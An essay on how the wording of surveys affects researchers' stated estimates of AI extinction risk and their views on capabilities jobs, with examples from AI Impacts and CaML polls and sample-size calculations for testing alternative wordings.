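The mean probability respondents gave for extinction from losing control of AI was 3.2 points higher than the mean for extinction from AI advances in general. It should be no higher, because AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways, such as terrorists using AI to engineer a virus. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 means differed in the same direction (20.5% for loss of control against 15.7% for AI advances in general), although the groups then were much smaller.

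Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. People often find a specific story more believable than the broader event that includes it, and "human inability to control" AI suggests such a story. But some respondents may have read the question as "if humans can't control AI, how likely is extinction?" The answer to that should be higher, so they wouldn't have been inconsistent.

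The medians make the effect look larger than it is. The median for loss of control is 10%, compared with 5% for the others, but the share of people who gave at least 10% was only four points higher than for AI advances in general. That difference doubled the median because it took the share past half. A journalist could truthfully report either figure as the typical researcher's estimate.

The question about HLMI's long-run effects told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes. On average, they gave the worst outcome 9%, less than they gave extinction in any of the direct questions. This is odd because assuming that HLMI will exist should raise the estimated risk, if it has any effect. The format may have lowered the figure, since respondents had to leave room for four other outcomes. But in 2022 the average for the worst outcome was 14%, close to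 the 15.7% for AI advances in general, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

Surveyors who borrow a question often change it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* took AI Impacts' question about AI advances, added a parenthetical with the word "unimpeded", and had people choose a range instead of writing a number. If respondents took "unimpeded" to mean that nobody would try to slow AI down, they were forecasting a more dangerous world. Everyone saw the same version, so nobody can tell how much this contributed to the audience's much higher estimates.

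Wording can change answers far more than it did for AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how Karger's team asked. Those who first saw example odds for unlikely events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway.

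### A change that made no difference

AI Impacts also tested a change to its question about how much society should prioritise safety research. All respondents saw the same definition of safety research and four examples. Half also saw a fifth, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. This addition could plausibly affect answers, since bias is a more familiar concern than long-term existential risk and might win over people who find extinction far-fetched.

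Including an extra example of safety research made no detectable difference among the 1,329 people who answered. With groups this large, the result rules out all but a small effect, so AI Impacts combined the answers. Most respondents probably had an opinion about safety research that one more example wouldn't change. An extra example might matter more in a question about capabilities jobs, where some people may imagine training a frontier model and others improving a chatbot's interface.

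### When respondents disagree about the question

Surveyors sometimes discover a wording problem only when respondents complain. In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which works to make AI compassionate towards all sentient beings, ran polls on disputed issues in alignment. A panel of 14 researchers privately answered 14 of the polls on an 11-point scale from disagreement to agreement. Forum readers then cast 1,444 votes on 15 polls, or about 96 per poll. None of the polls was about jobs, but the comments show how differently people can read the same short statement.

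The statement that divided readers most was that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML thinks some of the disagreement was about the word "neglected". People who agreed tended to compare the community's attention to this suffering with how much of it there is, while people who disagreed tended to compare that attention with what most people give, which is less. Someone could accept both comparisons and vote either way.

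*Community polls on alignment controversies II* let readers vote and leave comments. One reader took the claim that animal suffering "will not persist" after AGI to mean that it would fall to zero, which might require the end of all animal life. The organisers had meant a very large reduction. Another respondent said they changed an answer "quite a lot" after learning from an organisers' comment that they had misunderstood the question. A third said their answers could go from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions, and planned to put very little weight on the results.

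The scale also made some answers ambiguous. A respondent who chose the middle might have found the arguments balanced or might have had no idea, and CaML couldn't tell which unless they left a comment. The instructions told people to treat their level of agreement as the probability that the statement was true. That works for a forecast, but less well for a statement like "compassion should be one of AI's values", where "slightly agree" could mean that someone is slightly confident or that they think compassion matters slightly.

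These problems also make it harder to compare the panel with the forum readers. The panel leaned towards agreeing (+1.2 on a scale from −5 to +5) that the next dollar should go towards preventing extreme suffering instead of existential risk, and readers leaned equally far towards disagreeing. The panel included many people who work on suffering, which probably explains most of the gap. But CaML added clarifications after the panel gave feedback, so the two groups didn't see quite the same questions.

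CaML could have avoided some of this by interviewing a few people about the questions before the polls opened, as AI Impacts does with its new questions. The respondent who distrusted the results suggested making each question precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting site that needs clear rules for deciding who was right. They accepted that fewer people would then take part. Long definitions can put people off, and those who answer may not read them.

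Survey results can be misreported even when the questions are clear. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* was criticised for presenting its expert panel's average answer of 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that this scenario best matched reality. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if she expected that share of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording in its report.

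### An important problem isn't always one to work on now

People can agree that an argument raises an important problem without agreeing that anyone should work on it now. They may think it is too early, that nobody knows how to start, or that something else is more urgent.

AI Impacts summarised Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked three separate questions about it. In 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. If AI Impacts had asked only about importance, readers might have concluded that most AI researchers wanted their colleagues to switch to alignment.

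A respondent can call capabilities research a serious danger without thinking that any particular person should turn down a job. AI Impacts' question about pace is even less like a question about jobs than it seems, because respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, while an engineer who turns down an offer slows down one company at most.

### Four ways to ask about a capabilities job

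Surveyors could put the acceptability question in at least four ways:

1. Is it ever acceptable for someone worried about existential risk to take a capabilities role at a frontier AI company?
2. Are capabilities roles at frontier AI companies harmful on average?
3. Would you advise a worried graduate to accept this role, as a junior engineer on the training software at company X?
4. Would you accept this role yourself?

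Nobody has compared these versions, so what follows is reasoning about the answers, not a finding.

Asking whether it is ever acceptable to take a capabilities job should get the most approval, because one exception is enough for a yes. Experts 5 and 7 in the 80,000 Hours survey opposed capabilities roles by default but allowed exceptions, so both would presumably answer yes. A survey with only this wording might show near-unanimous approval from people who would advise most applicants to refuse.

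Respondents who think most of the jobs are fine could still agree that the jobs are "harmful on average." Suppose 90 out of 100 jobs each do one unit of good and the other 10 each do 20 units of harm. The average job then does 1.1 units of harm. A respondent who believes this should agree that the jobs are harmful on average, but could still accept most of them.

This difference came up when Grace (2023), a lead author of the AI Impacts surveys, posted charts showing that researchers gave an average probability of 31% to AI making the world markedly worse. One commenter was appalled that they kept working. Another replied that most machine learning researchers don't think their own research is dangerous, and that most of them are right. The first commenter compared this to Cold War scientists who could tell themselves they built only the rockets, not the warheads. If people judge their own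 work too kindly, "would you accept it?" will get more approval than it should.

Asking respondents whether they would advise a graduate to take a named role makes it much clearer which job they have in mind, but they still don't know the graduate. They may worry that she will adopt the company's way of thinking, and advise her to refuse a job they would trust themselves to take. They also wouldn't receive the salary. A senior safety researcher, on the other hand, might recommend the job to a graduate but never take it because it is too junior. Surveyors who ask whether people would accept a role should therefore also ask why, so that they don't mistake a refusal based on seniority for moral disapproval.

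The details of the job should matter as well. These expectations come from the arguments that experts gave 80,000 Hours and from its own advice:

| Detail | Change in the question | Expected effect on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Role | From adapting finished models for customers to making large training runs cheaper | Lower |
| Seniority | From junior engineer to head of training | Lower for people who focus on harm, but possibly higher for those who value influence |
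| Employer | From "a frontier company" to a named one | Depends on whether the respondent trusts it |
| Publication policy | From publishing advances to keeping them private | Higher for people who fear that advances will spread, but lower for those who want outside researchers to have access |
| Alternative job | From a safety job to ordinary software work | Higher, since she gives up less safety research |

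If a question leaves out details such as the role, respondents will supply their own. Suppose everyone surveyed thinks it is acceptable to work at a frontier company as a junior engineer but not as head of training. If half of them picture the first job and half the second, the survey will show an even split, although they all hold the same view.

Surveyors could avoid this by describing specific jobs and randomly varying the details. With two options for each of the five details, there are 32 possible jobs. Each respondent could judge four or five, and the surveyors could estimate how much each detail mattered. That would be more useful to someone with an offer than a single percentage for all capabilities jobs.

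### How many people a test would need

Suppose a surveyor wants to test whether "would you advise a worried graduate to accept this role?" gets more approval than "would you accept this role yourself?", and to be able to tell 50% approval from 60%. Surveyors usually set the test at 5% significance and 80% power. This means the test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when the wording has no effect, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

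With a different group of people for each wording, the number needed per group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 50% and 60%, *n* is about 390, so the surveyor needs about 780 people in total. At the 10% response rate of AI Impacts' fourth round, that would take about 7,800 invitations.

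A survey the size of AE Studio's would be far too small. If 125 people were split between two wordings, the surveyor could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 points, such as 50% against 75%. A true difference of 10 points would go unnoticed about four times out of five. (The 16 points mentioned earlier for a split of AE Studio's sample is the smallest observed gap that would count as significant. A true gap of that size would come out smaller about half the time, just by luck.)

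Comparing all four versions with one another takes six comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. With a standard correction for this, each version would need about 600 people, or 2,400 altogether, which is more than the 1,580 whose answers AI Impacts analysed in its latest round.

Giving everyone both wordings requires fewer people. Suppose that 15% of people approve only under the first wording and 5% only under the second, while the rest give the same answer to both. The difference is again 10 points, but about 155 people would be enough, because each person's two answers can be compared directly. But people like to appear consistent. Someone who has just advised a graduate to take a job may feel she has to say she would take it too, and the difference will then look smaller than it is. Putting other questions in between and randomly varying which wording comes first would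 help.

Large differences are much easier to detect. If 90% of alignment researchers said that taking a capabilities job was sometimes acceptable but only 50% would take a particular job themselves, about 20 people per wording would be enough to detect the difference. A survey like AE Studio's could therefore test the most important contrast among the four versions, but it could not detect a change of a few points from replacing "may" with "should".
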